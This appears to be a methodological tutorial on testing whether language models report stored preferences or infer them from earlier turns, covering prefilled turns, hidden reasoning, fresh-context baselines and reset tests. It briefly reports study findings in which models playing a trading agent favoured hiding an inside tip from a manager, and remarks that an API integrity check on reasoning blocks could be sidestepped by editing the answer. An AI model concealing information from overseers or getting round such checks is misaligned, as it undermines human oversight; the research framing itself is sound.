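# How to test whether a language model reports stored preferences or infers them from the conversation

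## The two hypotheses and what a model carries from one turn to the next

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. Developers train it on a very large amount of writing, then train it further to act as a chat assistant. If a user asks the assistant whether it would rather write a poem or fix a piece of code, it usually gives a definite answer, often with a reason.

Such an answer can arise in two ways. Training may have given the model a lasting preference for poems, which will show up in any conversation where the subject comes up. Or the model may have little or no stored preference and may infer its answer from the conversation so far. It wrote a poem a few turns ago, though nobody had pressed for one, so it concludes that it presumably likes poems. Both processes can produce the same answer, word for word. Researchers who survey models' opinions, or who check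 whether training produced the dispositions a developer wanted, usually hope to measure the stored preference. If the model is inferring its answer from the conversation, they are partly measuring the effects of their own questionnaire.

### Weights, context and sampling

A model consists mainly of its *weights*, billions of numbers that are set during training and stay fixed afterwards, even while people chat with the model. Anything the model uses from a conversation must come from the *context*, which is all the text it receives when it produces its next words, including earlier turns. A *fresh context* is a new conversation that contains none of those turns. Some chat products carry notes about a customer from one conversation to the next by pasting them into the context.

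The model receives the text as *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. In a chat, the software divides the text into the user's turns, the assistant's turns (the model's) and often a *system message* at the top, where a developer gives general instructions. In Gemma 4, a family of models with public weights, special tokens mark the start and end of every turn and a label gives the role, according to Google's *Gemma 4 Prompt Formatting*. The model can tell its own earlier words from anyone else's only by these labels and the style of the text. An experimenter with access to the raw text can write a sentence, put it after the model's label and run the model on the result. The added sentence is an *inserted turn*, which technical papers call a "prefill".

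With each new user message, the model's input is the entire earlier conversation plus that message, as Anthropic's *context windows* describes for the company's Claude models. From these tokens and its weights, the model computes long lists of intermediate numbers called *activations*. The software caches some of them to avoid recomputing them for the whole conversation at every new token. The cache is a memory in an engineering sense, but the software can rebuild everything in it from the text and the weights. Changing a word in the third turn invalidates the cache from that word on.

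The last step of the computation gives a score to every token that could come next, and the program turns the scores into probabilities. If z_i is the score of token i, then

P(i) = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

where T, the *temperature*, is a setting that the operator chooses. With two candidate tokens scoring 2 and 1, a temperature of 1 gives them 73% and 27%, and a temperature of 0.5 gives them 88% and 12%. At temperature 0 the program, by convention, just takes the highest score. Above 0 it draws at random in proportion to the probabilities, which is called *sampling*, and many systems cut off the unlikeliest tokens first.

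A single sampled answer is therefore weak evidence of what a model favours. Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, measured this with two open-weight models, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B. The models received a twenty-line equipment log and yes/no counting questions about it, and Shkolnikov read the probabilities before sampling. In most states the models favoured the true answer. But the sampling rule left some states where the false answer could still be sampled, 123 of 480 for Gemma and 31 for Qwen, and in those states about one sampled answer in five was false. An experimenter who wants to know a model's preference should read the probabilities where the software exposes them, and otherwise sample many times.

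### The text so far fixes the state

The text determines the activations, the activations determine the scores, and a sampling step then picks a token and adds it to the text. Only the sampling involves chance. If the weights stay fixed and nobody changes the activations, two conversations with identical text put the model in the same state, apart from rounding errors in the hardware. This is true even if the model wrote its side of one conversation and an experimenter typed it in the other.

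A model's only record of a conversation is the text, so replacing the assistant's turn replaces everything the model could use to establish what it did in that turn. The weights may make an inserted answer look unlike anything the model would normally write, but they contain no record of this particular conversation. Nobody can do the equivalent to a person. Psychologists have tricked people about which of two options they picked a moment earlier, but the person's brain went through the original choice and may retain some trace of it.

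Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Probing the Lack of Stable Internal Beliefs in LLMs*, gave several models a list of ten numbers, told each to pick one secretly, and had a second model ask yes/no questions about it, as in Twenty Questions. After every turn, they asked the model, in a separate copy of the conversation, which number it had picked. The answer changed on 43% of turns for GPT-4o, 38% for DeepSeek-v3.1, 17% for Seed-1.6 and 100% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The experiment ran at temperature 0, so random sampling of the model's own replies cannot be the cause. Luo and colleagues treated the answers as readings of an internal belief state and concluded that the models' hidden goals drift.

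Shkolnikov objects that the model may have had nothing stored that could drift. To test this, Shkolnikov gave Gemma and Qwen ten options, numbered 0 to 9, each with a two-digit value, and told them to choose one secretly and reply only "DONE". The test software, not the models, wrote the "DONE" and the yes/no answers to the five questions that followed. At six points, Shkolnikov branched the conversation, asked which option the model had chosen, and read the probabilities of the ten possible answers directly from the model's scores.

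Every run that reaches "DONE" has the same preceding text, so the model is in the same state each time, and that state cannot contain a choice that differs from run to run. As expected, the later answers were spread over the ten options. In another version, one extra sentence in the system message stated that the model's secret choice for this game was index 8, and index 8 then received about 99.9% of the probability. When asked for the value instead of the index, both models answered correctly in all 160 cases, and drift from one probe to the next fell to almost zero.

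Another version is the most relevant to stated preferences. Shkolnikov let sampling pick an option, wrote that option into the history and continued the conversation. The models then followed it in about 99% of branches, so they later reported a randomly drawn option as their choice. When Shkolnikov asked why, their explanations also fit the drawn option. When the system message had supplied both a choice and a reason for it (the option was even-numbered), the models repeated that reason.

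Two of the game's five questions, with the answers the software supplied, rule out every index except 8. A model that never chose an index can therefore move towards 8 late in the game by sound inference from the conversation. Some of the answer changes in Luo and colleagues' games are probably of this kind, since their questions also ruled out options. Shkolnikov included a condition in which the questions exclude nothing, which is the cleaner comparison for studying drift.

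The models were asked which option they had chosen, not whether they had come to like it. Once the choice is in the text, that question has a correct answer, and a model that gives it is only reading. The experiment shows that the models had only the text to go on when answering about their own past, and that they relied on it almost completely. It doesn't show whether they would also infer their tastes from it. The spread of answers also doesn't rule out a lasting tendency to favour some options. A model could somewhat favour 7 in every run because of something in its training, and still have made no hidden choice in any of them. One condition measured this tendency by telling the model to pick an option, with no game or secrecy.

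Baldelli, Zouaq and colleagues (2026) turned the same observation into a proof in *LLMs Can't Play Hangman*. Suppose a model hosts a game of Hangman and the visible conversation so far fits two different words. Some guess must get a different reply depending on which word is the secret. A model that sees only the visible conversation has the same probability distribution over replies whichever word it is supposed to be hiding, and one distribution cannot match two different required replies. The model therefore cannot both keep the conversation consistent with more than one word and always reply correctly for the secret word.

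The proof requires that the secret could have been different. If a model's weights led it to the same word in every game, it could answer every guess correctly without remembering anything. A lasting preference would work the same way, because the weights stay the same and can produce the same disposition afresh at every turn.

### What hidden reasoning changes

Many current models write out some reasoning before they answer, and chat products usually hide it from the user. The model can read this reasoning, like any other text, while it remains in the context. So a model can store a secret in its reasoning and read it in later turns if the software keeps the reasoning after the turn ends.

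Baldelli and colleagues measured how keeping or discarding the reasoning from earlier turns affects a model's consistency. Four open-weight reasoning models, two from the GPT-OSS family and two from Qwen3, hosted Hangman for four turns. The researchers then split each conversation into branches. In one branch they asked for the secret word, and in the others they asked whether it was a particular candidate that fit the letters so far. A model passed if it confirmed the word it had revealed and no other. The models passed in 2% to 12% of games when the researchers discarded the earlier reasoning, and in 82% to 98% when they kept it.

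The gain was less consistent across models in a game where the model plays a patient with a hidden illness. GPT-OSS 20B rose from 2% to 66% and Qwen3 235B from 14% to 82%, but Qwen3 32B rose only from 12% to 16%. So a private record makes it possible for a model to keep a secret stable, but doesn't guarantee that it will.

AI companies differ on whether a model keeps its reasoning from earlier turns. Google tells developers using Gemma 4 to strip that reasoning before sending the conversation back, except between calls to outside tools within one turn. The mid-2026 version of OpenAI's *Reasoning models* says that GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 carry over input and visible output but drop the reasoning. According to Anthropic's *Thinking*, Claude Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.6, their successors, and the newer Fable and Mythos models keep the reasoning from all earlier turns by default, while older Opus and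 Sonnet models lose it as soon as the user sends a new message.

Editing a model's earlier answer can give misleading results if its hidden reasoning stays in the conversation. Suppose a model reasons privately that it likes poems better and answers "poems". The experimenter changes the visible answer to "code" but sends the original reasoning back with it. If the model later returns to "poems", that looks like evidence of a firm preference, but the model may simply have read its earlier reasoning.

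Anthropic has blocked some edits of this kind on the newest Claude models, to stop others from training copies of its models. According to the company's *Preserved thinking*, the software checks whether anything before a block of reasoning has changed. If so, it returns an error, or removes the block if the developer has asked for that. The check applies to every account on Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, and to accounts opened since 31 August 2026 on Fable 5.1, Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5. But the reasoning behind an answer comes before the answer, so on a plain reading of the rule, an experimenter could change the answer and the check would still accept that reasoning.

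The safe course is to delete all hidden reasoning from the earlier turns, which Anthropic permits outside tool use, and to report the deletion. According to the same documentation, the interface rejects any request to Claude 4.6 and later models that ends in a prefilled assistant turn, so the experimenter cannot write the start of an answer and have the model finish it. This restriction does not cover a complete assistant turn that is followed by a user's question.

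### Two theories from human psychology

The idea that a speaker might learn its own attitudes from its own behaviour predates language models. The psychologist Daryl Bem proposed it for people in the 1960s and published the standard statement of it, called *self-perception theory*, in 1972. The theory holds that people come to know their attitudes and emotions partly by inferring them from their behaviour and its circumstances. Bem argued that, to the extent that internal cues are weak or ambiguous, a person is in much the same position as an outside observer, who has to rely on the behaviour. Circumstances matter because they can provide another explanation for the behaviour. If someone is paid a large fee to praise a product, an observer has little reason to think the person likes it, and on Bem's account the person has little reason to think so too.

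Leon Festinger's *theory of cognitive dissonance*, from 1957, describes conflict between "elements", the things a person knows or believes about the world, themselves or their own conduct. Two elements are dissonant if, considered alone, the opposite of one would follow from the other, as when someone smokes and knows that smoking is harmful. Dissonance is uncomfortable, so people try to reduce it, and they try harder when the elements are more important. The smoker can stop smoking or, failing that, look for new beliefs that fit the habit, for example by reading critics of the medical research. A person who has argued in public for something they reject can reduce the dissonance by rejecting it less.

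Self-perception theory and dissonance theory both predict that people's attitudes will shift towards what they have just done, and psychologists argued for decades over which one explained the findings. For a language model, the two theories make different predictions about strong preferences. Self-perception should have the most effect where the model has little preference of its own, because its internal cues are weak there. Dissonance requires an existing attitude that conflicts with the behaviour, and should grow with the importance of that attitude. Dissonance theory also posits discomfort, and a shift in a model's answers is not evidence of discomfort. Bem's self-perception theory assumes only a habit of inference, and it is the more natural starting point for a system whose entire record of its behaviour is text it can read.

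### Stored preference and contextual self-inference

A *stored preference* is a disposition, fixed in a model's weights, to favour one option across new contexts and different wordings. *Contextual self-inference* occurs when a model treats its own earlier turns as evidence of what it prefers and states an attitude on that basis.

A stored preference and a habit of inferring preferences from earlier turns are both fixed in the weights, because training produces both. The hypotheses differ in what the weights lead the model to favour. A model with a stored preference for poems favours them before the subject comes up. If the model instead infers its preferences, it favours whatever agrees with the assistant's earlier turns, which could just as well be code.

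Both can be true of one model, as a little arithmetic shows. Let L be the logarithm of the odds that the model answers "poems" and not "code", and suppose that

L = s + c·e

Here s is the stored lean towards poems, e is +1 if the model's earlier turn favoured poems, −1 if it favoured code and 0 if there was no such turn, and c is the strength of that turn's influence. Suppose s = 1 and c = 2. The model answers "poems" 73% of the time in a fresh context, 95% after its own turn favouring poems, and 27% after an inserted turn favouring code. Someone who saw only the 27% would conclude that the model prefers code, while someone who ran only fresh contexts would report a moderate preference for poems and miss that one inserted turn can reverse it. If s were 4, the model would still answer "poems" 88% of the time after the same inserted turn, so it would seem hard to sway even though c is unchanged.

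In real models, these effects may not simply add. If Bem's condition applies to them, c should shrink as s grows, and an experiment that uses only near-ties would overstate how suggestible the model is in general.

### Rival explanations of a shift

If a model's answers change after an earlier turn, self-inference is one possible explanation. Several others predict a change in the same direction, and some of them are more mundane and more likely before any testing.

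A *general context effect* is a shift towards whatever the context says, regardless of who is shown as its author. A page about the pleasures of poetry probably makes a pro-poetry answer more likely, much as it makes the word "stanza" more likely. Training teaches a model to continue text in keeping with what came before, so we should expect some effect of this kind by default.

*Compliance* is a shift towards what the user appears to want or believe. A user who asked for a poem and warmly thanked the assistant for it has hinted at which answer would please them. Under compliance, the assistant's own turn matters only as a clue to what the user wants. By Bem's reasoning, a turn the user requested is also weaker evidence from which the model could infer its own preferences, so it is useful to record what prompted the earlier turn.

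A model may also be *copying*, repeating the form of its earlier turns with no attitude involved. In *Probing the Multi-turn Planning Capabilities of LLMs via 20 Question Games* (2023), Zhang, Lu and Jaitly noticed that models playing Twenty Questions tended to keep repeating the pattern of their previous turns. Those models are long out of date, and current ones may copy at a very different rate. But copying is easy to check for. A model that copies repeats a letter, a position or a phrase, so an experimenter can relabel the options or reword the question until the same preference requires different words.

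The last rival is *inference from an assigned persona*. A system message may give the model a character, and the model may answer as that character would. Some of Shkolnikov's other tests suggest that this can work rather loosely. Gemma and Qwen played a stock-trading program that had acted on an inside tip, and Shkolnikov measured how far they favoured hiding the tip from a manager. When concealment protected the gains, telling the character that its objective was to maximise returns raised support for concealment by 12 percentage points in Gemma and 9 in Qwen. If the models had been pursuing that objective, the instruction should have lowered support when concealment forfeited the gains, but support still rose by 3 points in Gemma and 4 in Qwen. One possible reading is that the models answered from a general idea of how such a character behaves. The comparison was exploratory, though, and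 the checks on whether the models had understood the payoff rule fell below the standard Shkolnikov had set.

Persona inference is the hardest alternative explanation to separate from self-inference, because "the assistant" is arguably also a persona, which the model fills in from what the assistant has done so far. A workable way to distinguish them is by the evidence the model uses, which is a description of the character in persona inference and the character's own earlier turns in self-inference.

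In the table, the model favoured poems in an earlier turn and is later asked which it prefers. Each entry shows what should happen to the later answer if only that row's explanation applied.

| Explanation | Earlier turn removed | Earlier turn reversed (now favours code) | Same text credited to someone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stored preference | Still poems | Still poems | Still poems |
| Contextual self-inference | No lean left | Moves to code | No lean left |
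| General context effect | No lean left | Moves to code | Lean to poems stays the same size |
| Compliance | Lean stays if the user's apparent wish is still visible | Moves only if the reversal changes what the user seems to want | Grows if the user gets the credit; fades if a stranger does |
| Copying | No lean left | Moves to the words or label now present | Shrinks if the text leaves the assistant's side; may survive if the wording stays close by |
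| Assigned persona | Lean stays if the description of the character stays | Keeps to the description | Keeps to the description |

Removing or reversing the earlier turn can show that a stored preference is not the full explanation. Neither test can separate self-inference from a general context effect, because those two rows differ only in the last column. For example, the earlier turn's pull of 2 might consist of 1.5 from its content, whoever wrote it, and 0.5 from its appearing as the model's own turn. Removal and reversal show only the total, while crediting the words to another writer removes the 0.5 and leaves the 1.5.

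The difference may be small on the scale that experimenters usually report. With s = 1, changing the credit lowers the rate of "poems" answers from 95% to 92%, a change too small to detect with a few dozen samples. With s = 0, the same change lowers it from 88% to 82%. This is a reason to include some pairs of options between which the model is nearly indifferent in a fresh context, even though, if Bem was right, self-inference should also look strongest for those pairs.

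## Measuring the baseline in fresh contexts and testing whether a stance resets

In the formula L = s + c·e, s is the model's lean with no earlier turn, and c is the pull of an earlier turn. Working out c requires first measuring s by asking the model in fresh contexts. Asking "poems or code?" once in a new chat isn't enough, because the answer may depend on which option comes first.

### The baseline procedure

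For one pair of options, a reasonable procedure is:

1. Open a new conversation for every question, with the same system message each time or none.
2. Ask for a choice between the two options and allow no other answer.
3. Ask in both orders equally often, and change the labels if the options have any.
4. Repeat with several paraphrases, and put the choice inside a few different tasks.
5. Read the probabilities of the two answers, or sample every version many times.

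The first step is to ask each question in a fresh context, so that earlier answers don't shape later ones. *CAPE* (2025) measured that influence with a 120-item questionnaire. Without intervention, the models picked option (c) only two or three times. The researchers then falsified the history so that every earlier answer was (c). All the models chose (c) more often, and Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.1 8B switched to it completely.

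A forced choice avoids rating scales, which a model may use differently from one question to the next. It also removes non-answers, which matters because a model that declines to answer and later answers hasn't necessarily changed its preference. *Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion* (2026) followed 300 five-turn conversations with ten models, and only 31.5% ended with the verdict they began with. But the two most common changes between turns were from neutral to agreeing (76 cases) and from neutral to disagreeing (63). A drawback of forced choice is that a model with no preference still has to pick an option, and it often picks based on the order in which the options appear.

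To measure position bias, Yin, Vardi and Choudhary (2025, *Fragile Preferences*) asked GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3 Haiku and Llama 3 8B which of two wall colours was better for a child's room. Each model got four pairs, ranging from ideal colours to harsh ones, and answered 50 times in each order. At temperature 0, the models chose the same position at least 98% of the time in all twelve cases. Yin and colleagues had deliberately picked pairs in which neither colour consistently won, so the result applies to near-ties. Even so, someone who asked in only one order would have mistaken position bias for twelve firm preferences.

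The favoured position also changed with the quality of the options. At temperature 1, GPT-4o-mini chose the first colour 98% of the time for the ideal pair and 21% for the harsh pair. Claude 4 Sonnet, a larger model, chose it 91% and 2% of the time. So an experimenter can't measure position bias on one pair and subtract it from the others.

Averaging over both orders isn't enough either if the temperature is 0. A model that always takes the first option will pick each option half the time, whether it is indifferent or has a mild preference that position overrides. Yin and colleagues therefore distinguish three cases:

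- A preference is *robust* if the same option wins in both orders at temperature 0, and also wins more than half the time at temperature 1.
- It is *fragile* if position decides at temperature 0, but one option wins more than half the time at temperature 1 when both orders are counted.
- The model is *indifferent* if position decides at temperature 0 and the options split evenly at temperature 1.

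With 600 trials per pair at temperature 1, the model showed a statistically significant preference in eight of the twelve colour pairs. The preferences were small, for example 56% to 44%. A 56% preference is distinguishable from an even split with 600 trials, where the standard error is about 2 percentage points, but not with 100 trials, where it is 5 points.

Token probabilities make this cheaper. Suppose being listed first adds b to an option's log-odds. Then the log-odds of "poems" are

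L₁ = s + b when poems come first, and L₂ = s − b when they come second,

so s = (L₁ + L₂)/2. If s = 0.3 and b = 1.5, the model answers "poems" 86% of the time in one order and 23% in the other, and at temperature 0 it always takes the first option. Averaging the log-odds gives back 0.3, which corresponds to 57%. Averaging the two percentages gives 54%, which understates the preference. This assumes that position and preference add up, which an experimenter can check on a few pairs by comparing several wordings. If the model reasons before answering, the probability of its final word reflects the reasoning it has just written, so one reading is not enough and the reasoning itself needs repeated sampling.

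Labels and wording need to be varied, just as order does. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) tested 30 models on choices between a short-term and a long-term option, and changed the labels from a/b to x/y. Most models were almost perfectly stable at some time horizons, but several model families were less stable at others. *Alignment Revisited* (2025) used ten paraphrases of each question and counted how often the model followed each principle across them.

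Repeating each query guards against chance variation in sampling, even at low temperatures. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) gave GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 a subjective task, predicting the emoji for a tweet, and ran every query five times at temperature 0.2. Over half the queries got inconsistent answers, while both models were highly consistent on a mathematics task.

### A bare question is a context too

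In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) changed the task, whereas paraphrasing changes only the wording. They gave five models, from Llama 3.1 8B to Claude Sonnet 4.6, the same pairwise choices as a direct question and as part of four writing tasks: a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay and a video-blog script. There were no earlier turns, so none of the differences can come from a model reading its own past answers.

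Trhlik and colleagues had models compare 15 countries on traits such as "better vibes" and life expectancy, then tested whether each model's choices on each trait differed between two tasks. They differed in 37% of 300 comparisons. In controls on Llama 3.3 70B, changing the task made a significant difference in 22 of 60 comparisons, paraphrasing in 3 of 30, and changing the temperature in 8 of 150, which is about the 5% expected by chance. So a preference can stay the same across paraphrases and still depend on the task.

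A second experiment covered 50 outcomes, including saved lives, sums of money and nuclear war. The broad order was similar across tasks, with an average rank correlation of 0.96, but 61% of the outcomes changed rank significantly between at least two tasks. Trhlik and colleagues also computed how much of one outcome a model would trade for another. For the median pair, the highest rate across tasks was 2.47 times the lowest. The broad order is therefore a good candidate for a stored preference, but the trade-off rates, as measured so far, are not.

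On the subjective traits, all five models favoured the richer countries of the Global North more under the bare question than on average across the tasks, so the bare question didn't give a neutral midpoint. It is therefore better to report s as a range over several tasks than as one number. For later experiments, a set of questions whose answers barely change is useful, such as the stable-preference set that Wang and colleagues use when they insert opposite answers.

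Trhlik and colleagues leave open whether the task changes the model's preference or only its guess about what the user expects. Their models wrote up to 768 tokens of reasoning before choosing, which means that even in a fresh context, each choice followed text the model had written. The general pattern held when the models answered with a single token, so the reasoning can't fully explain it.

### The reset test

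The reset test adds a second and a third measurement to the baseline:

1. Measure the baseline in fresh contexts.
2. In a new conversation, try to shift the stance, for example by having the model argue for code over poems.
3. Ask the baseline question again in that same conversation.
4. Ask it once more in another fresh context.

In the formula, the three measurements give s, s + c·e, and s again. If the weights are fixed and the system has no memory, the last result is certain in advance, because the model receives the same text at step 4 as at step 1. A return to baseline is therefore not evidence of how firmly the model held either view, and it would happen even after a complete reversal at step 3.

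Step 4 is still worth running because it tests the system around the model. If the answers differ from those in step 1 by more than sampling error, something other than the visible conversation has changed. If they match, the experimenter can rule out a lasting change, within the precision of the measurement. With small samples, a non-significant difference is weak evidence of a match, so the experimenter should decide beforehand how large a difference would matter and collect enough answers to exclude it.

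The test can't show why the answer changed at step 3. A fresh context removes the model's own words, the user's request, the topic and the tone all at once, so the shift would disappear whether self-inference or a general context effect caused it. Hiding only the model's earlier answer and keeping the rest of the conversation better isolates the effect of self-inference.

Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) ran the first three steps on several models in *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*. In one condition, two models debated moral dilemmas and safety questions for ten rounds, each defending a side. GPT-5's stated beliefs then shifted in 54.7% of cases and Claude 4 Sonnet's in 24.9%. In another condition, models read political and historical works of up to 80,000 words and answered 51 political questions before and after. Grok 4's answers shifted on 27.2% of the questions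 and GPT-5's on 13.5%.

The reading results matter most here because a model that has only read a book has not argued for anything, so it has no advocacy of its own from which to infer a belief. Either the arguments in the text or a general context effect moved its answers. When Geng and colleagues masked the sentences most closely related to each question, the shifts did not consistently shrink, which they take as a sign that the broader framing affected the answers. In the debates, a model had both defended a position and read an opponent's case, so self-inference is one of several possible explanations. Subtracting the reading figure from the debate figure wouldn't isolate its effect, because the questions were different.

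Geng and colleagues did not measure whether the shifts persisted in a fresh context, and they list persistence as an open question. The argument above implies that the shifts end with the context for a bare model, but the question remains open for a chat product that remembers its users.

Step 3 also compares a long conversation with an empty one, so length or mere activity might affect the result. *AMEL* (2026) has a good control for this, comparing an item with no history to the same item after 5 to 50 earlier judgements that are mostly "yes", mostly "no" or evenly split. The even split shows the effect of a history that leans neither way. *ContextEcho* (2026) found that long coding sessions changed models' style and expressed preferences. In its controls, shuffled sessions and unrelated real sessions shifted style by a similar amount, but content-free filler did not. If an unrelated session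 has as much effect as the model's own, self-inference is a poor explanation of that effect.

### What can survive a new conversation

The reset argument holds only if a new conversation contains no trace of the old one. Several features of real systems violate this condition, and they don't all bias the results in the same direction.

Product memory is the most obvious way for a stance to carry over between chats. If the software saves a note that the assistant enjoys coding and pastes it into the next chat, the shift will survive step 4 and look like a change in the model. Summaries can have the same effect, since some programs replace old turns with a summary to shorten a long history, and an agent may carry that summary into its next session. The summary's wording can also change what the experiment tests. "The assistant wrote an essay about code" reports behaviour, whereas "the assistant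 prefers code" states a preference the model would otherwise have to infer.

A system message that is present at every step can make an answer that comes from the context look as if it came from the weights. If the developer trains the model further between steps 1 and 4, the two measurements come from models with different weights, and the difference between them may have nothing to do with the induction.

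The experimenter should call the model through an API, or run one with public weights, and log the full input. They should also keep the model version fixed and alternate baseline questions with questions asked after the induction, so that an unannounced update affects both equally. In a web product, they should at least start a new chat, and also turn off memory and personal instructions.

Khadangi, Marxen and colleagues (2025) came close to a reset test in *When AI Takes the Couch*, but faced the problem of the shared prompt. They interviewed ChatGPT, Grok and Gemini, treating them as therapy clients in some sessions, and counted recurring themes such as punishment, shame and fear of replacement. In 100 sessions each answer stayed in the context, and in another 100 each question started a new chat. Across all the models, the number of themes differed only slightly between the two kinds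 of session (0.13 standard deviations, 95% confidence interval −0.15 to 0.41). The data supported a difference smaller than 0.5 standard deviations but could not establish that it was smaller than 0.3.

The first answers contained 2.33 themes on average in both conditions. This is expected, because there is no history to remove at the first question. After that, the number of themes rose slightly from question to question when the history was kept and fell slightly when it was removed. Khadangi and colleagues conclude that each model has a stable tendency towards these stories, which history amplifies. But every fresh chat contained the interview's framing, and a therapy framing alone raised the number of themes by half a standard deviation compared with a neutral interview. The framing could explain much of the stability, although the themes also appeared without the therapy setting.

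### Stable answers that come from a name

A role in the prompt can produce very steady answers. In *Stable Personas* (2026), the self-ratings of models with an assigned persona changed by 0.2 points or less on average between the sixth and eighteenth turns. Observers' ratings of the strongest personas fell by 3.5 points over the same turns, so the self-reports did not reflect the fading behaviour.

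The assistant's own name can work the same way. In *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models*, Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji (2025) gave models eight positive and eight negative words and told them to write one of two names, such as "GPT" or "Gemini", after each. The score is the share of words assigned in favour of the model's own name, so 0.5 means no preference. In the ChatGPT web product, GPT-4o scored 0.98 against Gemini and 0.90 against Claude, over 80 fresh sessions for each comparison, which most experimenters would have called a stored preference.

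Lehr and colleagues then ran the same task through OpenAI's programming interface, with no system message, and the preference disappeared. They suspected that the model had been getting its name from the web product's system message. To test this, they added a one-line system message giving the model its true name, a rival's name, or the name of an invented model, "Kingo". They made 240 fresh calls in each condition. The table gives the average scores. The last two rows come from a variant that replaced the names with words such as "me" and "myself" on one side and "they" and "other" on the other.

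| Model tested | Preference measured | No system message | Told its real name | Told another name |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | GPT over Gemini | 0.53 | 0.94 | 0.00 (Gemini) |
| GPT-4o | GPT over Claude | 0.51 | 0.91 | 0.00 (Claude) |
| GPT-4o | GPT over Kingo | – | 0.92 | 0.00 (Kingo) |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Gemini over GPT | – | 0.99 | 0.56 (ChatGPT) |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Gemini over Claude | – | 0.90 | 0.12 (Claude) |
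| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Gemini over Kingo | – | 0.92 | 0.06 (Kingo) |
| GPT-4o | "Me" over "not me" | 1.00 | 0.99 | 1.00 (Gemini) |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | "Me" over "not me" | 0.78 | 0.87 | 0.88 (ChatGPT) |

GPT-4o's preference for "GPT" thus depended on one sentence in the context. The result for Kingo, a made-up product, is the strongest evidence, because the models can't have learned to prefer it in training. Models from the Llama, Qwen, DeepSeek and Mistral families also favoured their own names less when told they were a rival, though DeepSeek's score fell only from 0.96 to 0.61.

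Lehr and colleagues tested two simpler explanations. The first is that merely mentioning a name makes a model favour it. GPT-4o's results count against this: when the system message said that it was *not* ChatGPT, its score against Gemini was between 0.42 and 0.50, far below the 0.94 it reached when told that it was. The results for Gemini 2.0 Flash were less clear, because it kept favouring its own name under every such denial. The second explanation is role-play. Adding an instruction to be neutral and unbiased lowered GPT-4o's score only to 0.84 and left Gemini's at 0.99. Lehr and colleagues argue that a model merely playing a part would have played the neutral part. This is suggestive, but the instruction left the assigned name in place, and a character called ChatGPT could plausibly claim to be neutral and still think well of ChatGPT. Inference from an assigned persona could therefore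 still explain the results in the rows with names.

The rows with pronouns are different because the preference appears without a system message. Lehr and colleagues conclude that the models have a built-in association between "me" and "good", which attaches to whatever name they are given. Something in the weights must produce this result, but it may not concern the model itself. In human writing, "me" may appear with positive words more often than "not me" or "other" does, whoever is speaking, and Lehr and colleagues suggest that the association may come from language learned in early training. Having the model complete the list on behalf of a named stranger would help to distinguish a preference for itself from a general association between "me" and "good".

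For poems and code, the corresponding check is to repeat the baseline with no system message, with the model's real name, with an invented name, and with a role such as "coding assistant". Leaving out the system message is not enough with newer models. When Lehr and colleagues asked four reasoning models, including o3 and Claude Sonnet 4, which model they were, the models named the right family in 314 of 320 trials with no help from a system message. The name of such a model, and anything the model infers from it, can therefore affect the baseline in every fresh context, and only a false or invented identity can show how much.

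## Having the model write an essay and then asking its opinion

Step 2 of the reset test requires something that might shift a model's stance. Psychologists have a standard way to shift a person's stance called the *induced-compliance* procedure, in which an experimenter gets someone to argue for a position they don't hold and then asks for their real opinion.

### Why free choice matters in people

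The classic result comes from *Cognitive Consequences of Forced Compliance* (Festinger and Carlsmith, 1959). Students spent an hour on deliberately dull tasks, putting spools on a tray and turning pegs. The experimenter then hired some of them, for $1 or $20, to tell the next participant that the tasks were enjoyable. Afterwards, an interviewer who didn't know which group each student was in asked them to rate the tasks from −5 to +5. The average rating was −0.45 among students who weren't hired, −0.05 among those paid $20, and +1.35 among those paid $1.

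Festinger and Carlsmith had predicted that the smaller payment would produce the larger change. They suggested that dissonance depends on the ratio D/(D + C), where D is the sum of everything that conflicts with having made the statement and C is the sum of everything that fits with it. A payment of $20 is a good reason for having said something false, so it adds to C. If D is 1, raising C from 1 to 4 lowers the ratio from 0.5 to 0.2, and the student has less need to decide that the pegs were fun. Self-perception theory makes the same prediction, because the $20 explains why the student gave the speech.

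Later researchers mostly varied how much choice people had instead of how much they were paid. They reminded one group that writing the essay was voluntary and told the other group to write it. People in the second group could attribute the essay to the instruction, so their attitudes should have changed less. This comparison matters because arguing for a position can also persuade the person arguing. Festinger and Carlsmith discuss earlier experiments by Janis and King, in which people who improvised a speech changed their opinions more than people who listened to a speech or read one aloud. Janis and King thought the improvisers had come up with new arguments and convinced themselves.

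The evidence for the choice effect in people is weaker than it once looked. Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues (2024), in *A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance*, tested it on 4,898 people in 39 laboratories and found no significant difference in attitudes between the high-choice and low-choice groups. Writing against one's own view did shift attitudes compared with writing a neutral essay. Pauer, Linne and Erb (2024), in *From the Illusion of Choice to Actual Control*, reanalysed the data using participants' reports of how free they had felt, and found a shift only in those who reported high freedom. But those feelings weren't randomly assigned, and people who minded the position less may have felt freer to write about it.

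### GPT-4o's essays about Putin

In *Kernels of Selfhood*, Lehr, Saichandran and colleagues (2025) ran the procedure on GPT-4o, with Vladimir Putin as the topic. Across the 150 conversations in Study 1, GPT-4o wrote 50 essays supporting Putin, 50 opposing him and 50 control essays about the normal distribution.

The opening message explained that the researchers were collecting essays as material for a future study. GPT-4o could "freely choose" whether to present Putin as a good or a bad leader, but they already had a few essays of one kind and needed more of the other. After the essay, of about 600 words, the next message announced an unrelated task. It asked GPT-4o not to base its answers on the previous one, and to give its true perceptions based on its broad knowledge. The model then rated four things on 7-point scales:

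- how good a leader Putin is overall
- how positive or negative he is for Russia
- how effective his economic policies have been
- how visionary or short-sighted he is

Each question went into its own branch of the conversation, so no rating could affect another. To guard against compliance, Lehr and colleagues told the model to ignore the essay. The instruction probably helps, but the essay is still in the context when the model answers.

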